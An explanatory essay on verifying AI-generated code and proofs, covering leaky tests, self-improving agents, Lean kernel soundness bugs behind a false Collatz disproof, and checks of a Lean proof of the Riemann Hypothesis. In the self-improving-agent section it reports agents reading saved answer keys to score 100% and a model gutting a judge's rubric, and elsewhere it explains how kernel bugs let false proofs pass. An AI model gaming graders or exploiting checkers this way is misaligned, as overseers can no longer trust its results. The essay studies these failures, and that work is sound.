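This differs from the mathematical experiments in which candidates learned to exploit a checker. The share of passes that were wrong (*q* in the previous section) barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake, and the wrong programs had no obvious trick in common. In the largest persistent group of wrong passes, all 55 programs were different. Right and wrong programs also got the same reward if they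 passed, so training gave no direct reason to prefer the wrong ones, except when every passing program in a group was wrong. This happened in about 12% of the groups that contained a pass.

Zhang examined all 2,821 apparent false acceptances by the original tests and found that only 47.6% of the programs were wrong. The other cases had causes such as faults in the MBPP+ tests or time limits. This analysis was exploratory, and the estimate was at first 68.8%, before Zhang refined the rules for classifying programs. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

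A developer can find leaky tests before training begins. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each exercise and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. On exercises with at least one such program, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training also failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the other exercises.

The result may not hold for larger models or longer tasks. Training two of the small models for 800 steps showed no increase in false acceptances either, but one of those tests was too weak to rule out a modest increase. Zhang discloses that language models wrote and ran the code and drafted the paper, while a person approved the design and made the final decisions about which programs were wrong. The preregistration and released data let others check the work without trusting those models.

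### Mechanical checks for self-improving agents

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues that mechanical checks should have the final say when an AI system rewrites its own instructions. In the system it describes, one model proposes a change and another reviews it. Fixed rules can reject a change even if the reviewer approved it, and the reviewer can't overrule them. The system also measures performance after each change and reverses the change if performance drops.

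The mechanical checks intervened 13 times over about 50 rounds. In six of those cases, the reviewing model had approved a change that lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that a model's approval of a change is a poor substitute for running it.

The same paper also gives evidence that a mechanical check can be badly wrong. In an early version, a model replaced a judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the judge's replies, so it gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's own scores had been, and an automatic rule selected the ruined prompt as the best. In another case, a data-processing bug had marked a faulty contract as compliant. The system then deleted correct tax rules from an agent's instructions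 to make the agent's answers match the label.

Some agents also found saved answer keys in their workspace and scored 100% on a set of 47 contract tasks, compared with 68.1% without the keys. One task revealed that they had used the keys, because its key mistakenly treated an ordinary full stop as a serious breach, which no honest reading of the contract would do. The system being graded must be unable to access or alter the grader, whatever kind of grader a developer uses.

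According to the paper, a model supplied most of the reference labels for the code-quality scores discussed earlier, but people labelled the compliance cases.

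## A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that a proof checker accepted

A software test tries a program on a few inputs, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. But the program that checks the proof can have bugs too. In July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a formal disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The disproof was invalid, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it only because of a bug in Lean.

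The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating the procedure from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it in nearly a century.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Broekhoff (2025). In Lean, every statement is a type, which describes a kind of data. A proof of the statement is a piece of data of that type, called a proof term.

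Take the statement "if *p* and *q*, then *q* and *p*". A proof of "*p* and *q*" is a pair that contains a proof of *p* and a proof of *q*. To prove the whole statement, one writes a function that takes such a pair, *h*, and returns

(second part of *h*, first part of *h*).

If the author forgets to swap the parts, the function proves only "if *p* and *q*, then *p* and *q*", so Lean rejects it as a proof of the original statement.

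Checking a real theorem works like this:

1. A person or an AI system writes a statement and a proof, usually with commands that leave Lean to fill in small steps.
2. A large program called the elaborator turns them into a complete statement *T* and a proof term *t*.
3. A smaller program, the kernel, works out the type of *t* by fixed rules and accepts the proof only if that type matches *T*.
4. On request, Lean lists the axioms the proof relies on, which are statements it assumes without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses at most three standard ones. If the author has left a gap, it also appears in this list.

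In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Mario Carneiro, who works on Lean's foundations, described the kernel as a backup for the elaborator. The elaborator does its own checking, but it is much bigger and more likely to have bugs, so the kernel checks its work again.

Nobody has to trust the author either, as long as the kernel is sound, meaning that it accepts only proofs that follow from the axioms and rules. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) relied on this. It took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as *xy* = *yx*, and determined for every ordered pair of different laws whether the first implies the second. That made 22,028,942 questions, too many for human referees to check. Volunteers and automated provers worked on them together, and the project accepted an answer only if Lean had checked it.

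Someone still has to confirm that *T* means what people think it means. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out that this is a much smaller job for a result like Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a very long proof but a short statement.

### Why one proof of "False" is enough

Lean has a built-in statement called False, which should have no proof. A proof of it would be a contradiction, and a contradiction allows anyone to prove anything. Suppose that both *p* and "not *p*" have proofs, and let *q* be any statement at all:

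1. Since *p* is true, "*p* or *q*" is true.
2. Since *p* is also not true, the true part of "*p* or *q*" must be *q*.
3. Therefore *q* is true.

Here *q* could be the Collatz conjecture, its negation or the claim that 0 = 1. Once the kernel accepts a proof of False, anyone can "prove" any statement with one more step. Kumar could have used the same bug to "prove" the conjecture instead of "disproving" it.

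A kernel with a soundness bug still rejects nearly all ordinary mistakes, so the share of wrong proofs that pass (*f* in the first section) may be too small to measure. But every false statement has at least one proof that passes, and an author who knows about the bug can write it.

### The missing check

De Moura's post-mortem, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, gives the dates. Kumar published his AI-assisted disproof on 25 July. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

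The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its members. For example, a list of numbers is either empty or a number followed by another list. A type is nested if its definition puts the type itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle nesting, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, here a special version of "list" for trees.

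A phantom parameter is a type parameter that none of the type's data uses. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped any phantom parameter and the expression the author had supplied for it, so it never checked that the expression was well formed. An author could therefore supply a malformed expression and use it to prove False.

Writing the same definition in the ordinary way would have produced an error message, because the elaborator did check the expression. But Lean also lets users write metaprograms, which are programs that construct Lean code, and a metaprogram can bypass the elaborator's check by sending a definition straight to the kernel.

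The post-mortem classifies this as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. That is reassuring about the theory, but users rely on the program, which accepted a false disproof.

### One proof for two checkers

Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs from untrusted authors. It runs the author's code in isolation, exports the finished proof as plain data and checks it against a statement from a separate, trusted file. This blocks many tricks that involve metaprograms. But according to Lean's release notice of 28 July 2026, the Collatz bug worked even with Comparator, because the export preserved the malformed definition and the kernel then accepted it.

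A further precaution is to run a second kernel written by someone else. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, is the main independent kernel for Lean, and it checks the expression that the official kernel skipped. But a version of Nanoda from about a week earlier also accepted Kumar's disproof, because of an unrelated bug. That version didn't check the name of a type in expressions that extract one part of a larger piece of data, and Kumar's disproof had such an expression in the part the official kernel skipped.

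Jeremy Chen had already reported Nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of Nanoda would have rejected the disproof on the day Kumar published it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

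Two checkers give much less protection against a deliberate search than against accidents. Suppose that each wrongly accepts one in a million of the faulty proofs that people write by mistake, and that their failures are independent. Then both will accept only one in a trillion of those proofs. This calculation assumes that nobody chose the proof for its effect on the checkers. The risk from a capable search depends on whether any invalid proof passes both checkers, however rare such proofs are.

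For the same reason, a low error correlation, which is valuable in a panel of judge models, would not have ruled out Kumar's disproof. The two bugs were unrelated, but an author who knew both could combine them. Training on both checkers' verdicts could lead a candidate to such a proof even if nobody intended to cheat.

More checkers still help, because a false proof has to pass all of them and its author may not be able to make it do so. But the checkers need to be implemented independently. Lean4lean, a third kernel, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was translated from the official code.

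### Other bugs that AI helped find

Kumar's bug was one of at least five soundness bugs that people found with AI help between July and September 2026. The table is based on Lean's release notes and the post-mortem.

| Fix released | Found by | What went wrong | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The kernel allowed an undefined variable in one kind of definition | Comparator unaffected |
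| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | The kernel skipped an expression in nested types | Comparator and lean4lean affected; Nanoda did not share the bug |
| 21 August | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | The kernel's answer to whether two expressions were equal could depend on earlier questions | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| 21 August | Selsam, with internal models | The kernel let one kind of malformed expression through instead of reporting an error | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably unaffected |
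| 21 August | Selsam, with internal models | A counter used in managing memory could overflow | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime unaffected |

Lean's notice of 22 July plays down Hulin's bug because exploiting the bug required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

The equality bug was a small fault in how the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal. The check sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so it might not find that *A* equals *C* when comparing them directly. But if the kernel had already found that *A* equals *B* and that *B* equals *C*, it combined those stored results and concluded that *A* equals *C*. According to Lean's notes of 21 August, a crafted input could exploit this inconsistency to derive False. The repaired kernel stores each result separately.

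The release of 10 August fixed three more soundness bugs, one of which affected users of Comparator, according to Lean's notes for that version. The developers have also added defensive checks. For example, the kernel now checks some of the rules it generates for inductive types, which it previously accepted without checking.

According to Lean's notes of 14 September, Selsam's three bugs were found through adversarial testing with AI, and triggering them takes a deliberately constructed input. They matter for proofs from untrusted sources, but not for a mathematician checking her own ordinary code. An AI system being trained to produce proofs is also an untrusted source, so the bugs matter to developers who train models on Lean's verdicts.

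### A contradiction outside the kernel

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of code that appear to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault behind this widely shared example was not a kernel bug. The security company found it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a method of reviewing code.

The fault was in a function that extracts part of a text. If someone asked for one character at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original. Lean has a command, `native_decide`, that settles a claim by running compiled code. An author could use it to prove that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove anything.

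Using `native_decide` adds an axiom to the proof, which amounts to assuming that the compiled code gave the right answer. That assumption was false here, but the kernel correctly checked what followed from it. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms in Lean would have seen the extra one, whereas a bug in the kernel may leave no such trace.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report. Another contributor corrected the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code within five days.

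### Who checks the checker?

These bugs revived an old objection to formal proof. If people trust a theorem because a program checked it, they need a reason to trust the program. If their reason is that a second program checked the first, they need a reason to trust the second, and so on without end.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) raise this objection to 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, 162 of them with proofs checked by Lean. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. They now argue that machine checking only hides the need for trust, because a reader of a Lean proof has to rely on the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system. They cite Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a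 flaw into the programs it builds, including new copies of itself, without leaving any sign in their source code.

The events of 2026 support much of this. The memory counter in the table belonged to Lean's runtime, the software that supports Lean programs, including the kernel, while they run. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, the overflow could lead to a proof of False even though the kernel's rules were correct. Lean also had to require a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could produce unsound results. DeMillo and Lipton are right to reject the claim on Lean's website that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness".

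Other parts of their argument are weaker. They include the language model's reasoning among the things a reader must trust, but the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how the model found it. They also mention manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised because of errors. Since Lean had checked fewer than a quarter of the manuscripts, those errors don't show that the checker failed. They blame Nanoda's acceptance of the Collatz disproof on "shared architectural blind spots", but the post-mortem describes two unrelated bugs. Their diagnosis fits lean4lean better, and perhaps the August bug where Nanoda accepted the same false proof as the official kernel.

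DeMillo and Lipton also warn that one false lemma in a shared library could corrupt everything built on it. This is possible because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. But once developers repair a kernel, they can run the whole library through it again, and any proof that depended on the bug will fail. Mathematicians have no comparable way to find every result that relied on an error in a published paper.

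One reply to the regress is to make the kernel smaller, so that people have to trust less code. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has only about 500 lines. It has no built-in rules for inductive types, so a program outside the kernel has to construct them from simpler principles and justify every step. A mistake in that program would normally make the construction fail and could not create a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, which is convenient but adds trusted code that could contain bugs.

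In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, draws lessons from the Collatz case but acknowledges that soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle too and that, for all he knows, someone will find a monstrous one tomorrow. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) had written that the idea of securing a proof assistant against a dishonest contractor who tampers with it "smacks of paranoia". Four years later, Lean's developers were fixing bugs that mattered mainly for dishonest proofs.

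Paulson also observed that an independent checker is a lot of code, so it will not satisfy a sceptic who distrusts computers altogether. For such sceptics, he recommended writing formal proofs that people can follow. That is good advice for a proof of ordinary length, but Trail of Bits reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines.

Another reply is to prove that the checker is correct. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (the same Kumar who published the Collatz disproof) describe a version of HOL Light. They used a different proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that it produces only valid theorems. The proof covers the machine code that runs, so it also addresses much of Thompson's worry about compilers.

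Verifying Candle in HOL4 doesn't end the regress, since HOL4 might have a bug and the processor might not match its formal description. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so a proof that a checker's logic is consistent has to assume something beyond that logic. But a programming mistake in Candle could make it accept a false theorem only if HOL4 had also wrongly accepted a proof that the mistake wasn't there.

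Carneiro and others are working towards a similar proof for lean4lean. Nested inductive types, the source of the Collatz bug, are among the last parts left to cover.

The most important difference between a proof checker and a judge model is how people discover their mistakes. Showing that a judge wrongly passed an answer requires knowing the right answer, but a proof of False that a checker accepts is enough to show that the checker is unsound, because no such proof can be valid. Anyone could therefore confirm the bug by running Gopinathan's short version of the disproof, without first settling the Collatz conjecture.

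The lack of such a proof is much weaker evidence, since no list of failed attacks can prove a program safe, as Kang and Kim point out in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026). They also say that a verifier settles each proposed proof with certainty if its formal system is consistent and fixed in advance. That is true of the mathematical rules for proofs, but in July Lean's kernel was applying those rules incorrectly.

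The regress objection differs from the circularity objection. In epistemic circularity, as Alston described it, the evidence that a source is reliable comes from that source itself. In the regress, each layer is checked by something different, such as a second kernel, a proof in another system, or a programmer who reads ten lines of code and sees the mistake. None of these provides certainty, but each could reveal an error in the checker. The regress also affects human referees, who depend on their memories, textbooks and colleagues being trustworthy, so it is no reason to prefer referees to a proof checker.

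### A wager on the next false proof

Two specialists in formal methods have made a public bet of $256 on whether a false proof will fool experts. One of them, Max, wins if all of the following happen within a year of the announcement:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result, and it passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it and discuss it publicly.
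- The proof turns out to be flawed, but it takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover this.

The loser will pay the winner's chosen charity. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement, so a win for Max would not necessarily mean that a kernel had failed.

Max expects AI companies to train models heavily on Lean proofs because the checking is automatic, and he thinks such training consistently produces models that cheat. He also says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its bugs by looking for them or found some because a model exploited them during training.

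His opponent, Thomas, writes metaprograms for Lean and agrees that more soundness bugs will surface and that some model will probably exploit one. He is betting on the people who will examine the exported proof, which is inert data they can inspect in many ways without running the author's code. For example, writing out the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code produces an error. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, since a language model can easily write 100 million lines.

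Max says Kumar's disproof would not have won the bet. According to Max, Kumar used it as a cheeky way to launch a company that relies on Candle, and anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the cheating. If so, a language model spotted an error that the official kernel and a week-old copy of Nanoda had both missed.

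## The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof, developed with Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, which is the size of proof that worries Thomas.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a complex number *s* with real part greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum

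ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and a standard method extends it to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note, which *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) summarises. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar hypothesis about curves over finite fields using polynomials that vanish to a high order. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this order of vanishing. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it through a long chain of "theta lifts", which transfer highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries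 to another.

He did not claim to understand all of it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as "presenting the world with a complete argument before having mastered" much of the surrounding mathematics. He also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, but said three days later that he had been joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

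Neither the author nor any referee could vouch for the whole argument, so confidence in it had to come from computer programs. The 26 November Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* concedes that having one computer check another's work "sounds worryingly circular".

### Five checks and the errors they catch

The maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof a day after its release (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed record of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The table gives the results he reported on the first day.

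| Check | Error it would catch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the source code | A missing file or a step that Lean can't follow | All 175,187 files compiled without errors |
| Replay the compiled files in the kernel | A theorem that reached the files without passing the kernel | The kernel accepted every file |
| Run separate checkers | A bug in the official kernel | nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche accepted the proof |
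| List the axioms | A gap, or an extra assumption | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the statements | A theorem with the right name and the wrong content | Two tools found a match |

A Lean file can compile without errors even though its theorem has not properly passed the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let the `apply?` command report success without producing a theorem that had properly passed the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. Compiling a file also runs any metaprograms in it, and a malicious one could write a theorem into the compiled file without sending it to the kernel. The replay guards against this by reading the compiled files and passing their contents through the kernel again.

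But the replay relies on the official kernel, so it would have missed a bug like the one behind the Collatz disproof. For the next check, Sutherland exported the proof as a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Lean4lean checked the compiled files instead. It reached its default step limit in five of them and accepted those five after Sutherland raised the limit.

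If Lean's logic were inconsistent, even separately written checkers that applied its rules correctly would accept proofs of false theorems. Con-leche addresses this risk with a formal proof, which assumes set theory, that it can never accept a false theorem. Its author is Joachim Breitner, whose suggestion about the Nanoda bug appeared in the previous section.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes an abandoned forerunner that shows how set theory can justify trust in Lean. This earlier checker translated each Lean expression *e* into a set, written [*e*]. Whenever it concluded that *e* had type *t*, it also had to prove that [*e*] was a member of [*t*], and whenever it treated two expressions as equal, it had to prove that their sets were equal. A bug in the checker would have left it without the required proof. But constructing so many small proofs made the program too slow for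 practical use.

The Lean and Mathlib communities list the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof by 21 November, but Maier reports that the kernel's runs on the full export had still not finished the next morning. The communities may have meant the replay of the compiled files, which had finished. The discrepancy mattered less after 26 November, when the official kernel accepted a much shorter proof of the same theorems.

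The list of axioms reveals a simpler trick, which is to declare the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it by citing that axiom. The kernel will accept this because the conclusion follows from the assumption. The three standard axioms assume far less. One of them lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection.

An extra axiom can be legitimate, but people have to judge whether it is. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended Alpöge's method to other zeta functions. Its Lean code assumes three published theorems as axioms. An independent check confirmed that the code uses only those three, but someone must still check that each axiom matches the theorem it cites.

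The last check is whether the proved theorem actually states the Riemann Hypothesis. An author could define "RiemannHypothesis" to mean 1 + 1 = 2 and prove that. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the theorem, leaves the proof blank and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche each confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the one in that file. Sutherland also found that the copy of Mathlib used for the proof was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had changed a definition there.

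### Does the formal statement mean the Riemann Hypothesis?

No number of checkers can rule out the possibility that the formal statement differs from what Riemann conjectured. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* overlooks this when it says the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time.

Kang and Kim distinguish a statistical proposer, which suggests candidate proofs, from a deductive verifier, which decides whether a candidate *p* is a proof of a statement σ in a fixed formal system *T*. In this case Claude was the main proposer and the checkers were the verifier. Getting from their verdict to the Riemann Hypothesis takes three steps, each with its own condition:

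1. The checkers accept *p*, so *p* is a proof of σ in *T*, provided the checkers work correctly.
2. There is a proof of σ in *T*, so σ is true, provided the axioms and rules of *T* never lead to a false conclusion.
3. σ is true, so the Riemann Hypothesis is true, provided σ says what Riemann conjectured.

None of these conditions mentions Claude. Kang and Kim prove that even a perfect proposer changes only the order in which candidates arrive, not which questions the verifier can settle. They also say that the question of whether a formal record represents the world correctly arises in learning from data but not in proving. That is true of checking whether *p* proves σ. But the third condition raises a similar question that only people can answer, which is whether a formula represents what people mean.

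In ordinary notation, the definition in Mathlib says:

for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any *n* = 0, 1, 2, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

The condition with *n* excludes the trivial zeros. Without it the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns a value there. The condition *s* ≠ 1 stops that value from affecting the hypothesis.

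The meaning of the formal statement depends mostly on how ζ is defined. Suppose someone had defined it in Lean as the infinite sum for every *s*. Lean's library assigns such a sum the value 0 when it diverges, as it does at *s* = 0.3. This function would therefore have a zero with real part 0.3, and anyone could disprove the resulting "Riemann Hypothesis" in a few lines that every checker would accept.

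Mathlib's definition avoids this error, and readers can confirm that without studying its internal details. The library contains proofs that its zeta function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties.

The statement is also older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it in March 2025, more than 18 months before Alpöge's announcement, so neither he nor Claude could have worded it to suit their argument. A December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive was about how to specify target theorems in Lean so that people could check whether a human or an AI had really proved them.

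Alpöge's release also proves four other theorems, on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, shows that one file in the release defines these four statements. Because the statements came from the same side as the proof, readers need to examine them more carefully. The file is short, though, and the number theorist Michael Rubinstein has published an explanation of why the statements correctly express the intended theorems. Mathematicians also use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for claims about much broader families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover.

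Another way to test a formal statement is to see what follows from it. Maier reports that volunteers combined the proof with earlier Lean work to derive Robin's inequality. This says that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of *n* is less than

e^γ · *n* · ln(ln *n*),

where γ is about 0.577. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the bound is about 39,878. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that this inequality holds for every such *n* exactly when the Riemann Hypothesis is true. A reader who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can therefore examine a statement about divisors and logarithms instead.

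In Kang and Kim's terms, Robin's inequality is a claim about infinitely many cases, but a single example, the proof itself, is enough to establish that the inequality has a proof. That example is like the certificates discussed earlier.

### How formal statements go wrong

Wrong formal statements are common in less scrutinised collections. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five sets of problems that researchers use to test theorem-proving models. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of these sets, which contain about 10,000 problems. Many warnings concern the same problem in several versions, and some are false alarms. But in 398 cases, the programs demonstrated the fault, for example with a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

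The errors differ in their effects:

- **A statement can be too easy.** One problem concerned the shortest period of a repeating sequence, so its authors specified that the sequence must not repeat with any smaller period. In Lean the smaller numbers included 0, and every sequence repeats with period 0. No sequence could meet the conditions, which meant that any conclusion followed from them.
- **A statement can be incomplete.** Another problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The Lean version left out the second part.
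- **A statement can be false.** A third said that the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* satisfy *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, with *u* = *y* − 2*x*. But *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 is a solution, and it makes the left side √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. Someone had swapped *x* and *u* in the original English.

A model gets undeserved credit for "solving" the first problem and is unfairly penalized for failing the third. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such faults can raise or lower a model's reported score.

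People who look for these errors can also make them. The paper criticises the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that a space be finite-dimensional, which it says the theorem requires. But the theorem also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces, by the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms, so the Lean version is true even though it differs from the exercise.

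These error rates are a poor guide to whether Mathlib states the Riemann Hypothesis correctly. The test sets contain thousands of statements, and few people had reason to study any one of them closely. Specialists in both Lean and number theory have vetted Mathlib's statement, and other mathematicians read it again in November.

OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the Lean proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. This is one critic's reading, and a proof checker could not show whether he is right.

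### Are Claude and Lean different enough?

The Hindustan Times article gives two reasons why checking Claude's work with Lean is not circular. First, programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Second, Claude and Lean are "fundamentally different beasts", since AI models are statistical while a proof checker follows its rules literally.

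The second reason addresses the most common doubt about Claude, which is that a language model may write a step that looks right but is wrong, and a judge model may find the same step convincing. A proof checker rejects an invalid step however plausible it looks.

Lean's result is valuable because its rules cover everything needed to show that σ follows from the axioms, and because people have good evidence that the checkers apply those rules correctly. Being a different kind of system from Claude is not enough by itself, nor is it strictly necessary. A spelling checker also applies its rules literally and is quite unlike Claude, but a proof that passed it could still be wrong about the zeros of a function. And if a language model wrote a proof checker, people could still test the program or prove it correct.

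The article's first reason is weaker against a deliberate search for bugs, as the Collatz disproof showed. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues, citing the `apply?` bug, expect models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward. DeepSeek's model may have found that bug without searching for it, but its "proofs" were just as worthless.

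An exploit in Alpöge's proof would have had to get past con-leche, a kernel formally proved to accept no false theorem. It would also have had to survive the rewrite that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released on 25 November, which has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the code and that some parts of the argument are entirely new. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran Comparator on this version with six kernels, including lean4lean, con-leche and the official one. All six accepted it, and its theorems are identical to Alpöge's. Claude might in principle have carried a hidden fault into the shorter version, but hiding it would have been harder in so much less text.

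Claude also had a part in the checking, because Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and execute commands. If Claude had checked the wrong file or misreported a result, and everyone had relied on its report, the circularity would have returned.

However, other people can repeat the work without Claude and get the result directly from the checker, so they don't have to rely on Claude's account of it. Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and a digital fingerprint of each file, so others can confirm they have the same data. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes less than four minutes on a machine that can run 64 threads at once. Dozens of people had produced an identical export by the time of the joint statement.

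### Correctness, understanding and the prize

A checker's approval shows that a theorem is true but not why. According to Maier, in late November nobody could explain the whole proof, not even Alpöge. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Sutherland, who called the result a "human triumph" but said much work remained to understand its mathematical details.

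Rubinstein has begun that work with a 265-page draft, written with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates, then reduces the inequality to 13 further claims, none of which it proves outright. Root.cz describes two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, which AI systems also did much to prepare and which no independent mathematician has fully reviewed.

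Lean doesn't check written explanations of a proof. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came with a paper and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond, although Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. If one language model explains a Lean proof and another confirms that the explanation is faithful, the circularity objection fully applies to that confirmation, even though it doesn't apply to the proof.

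A proof that people can understand may still be uncertain. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, and Understanding AI reports that they were still working through it after Lean's checkers had processed 17 million lines.

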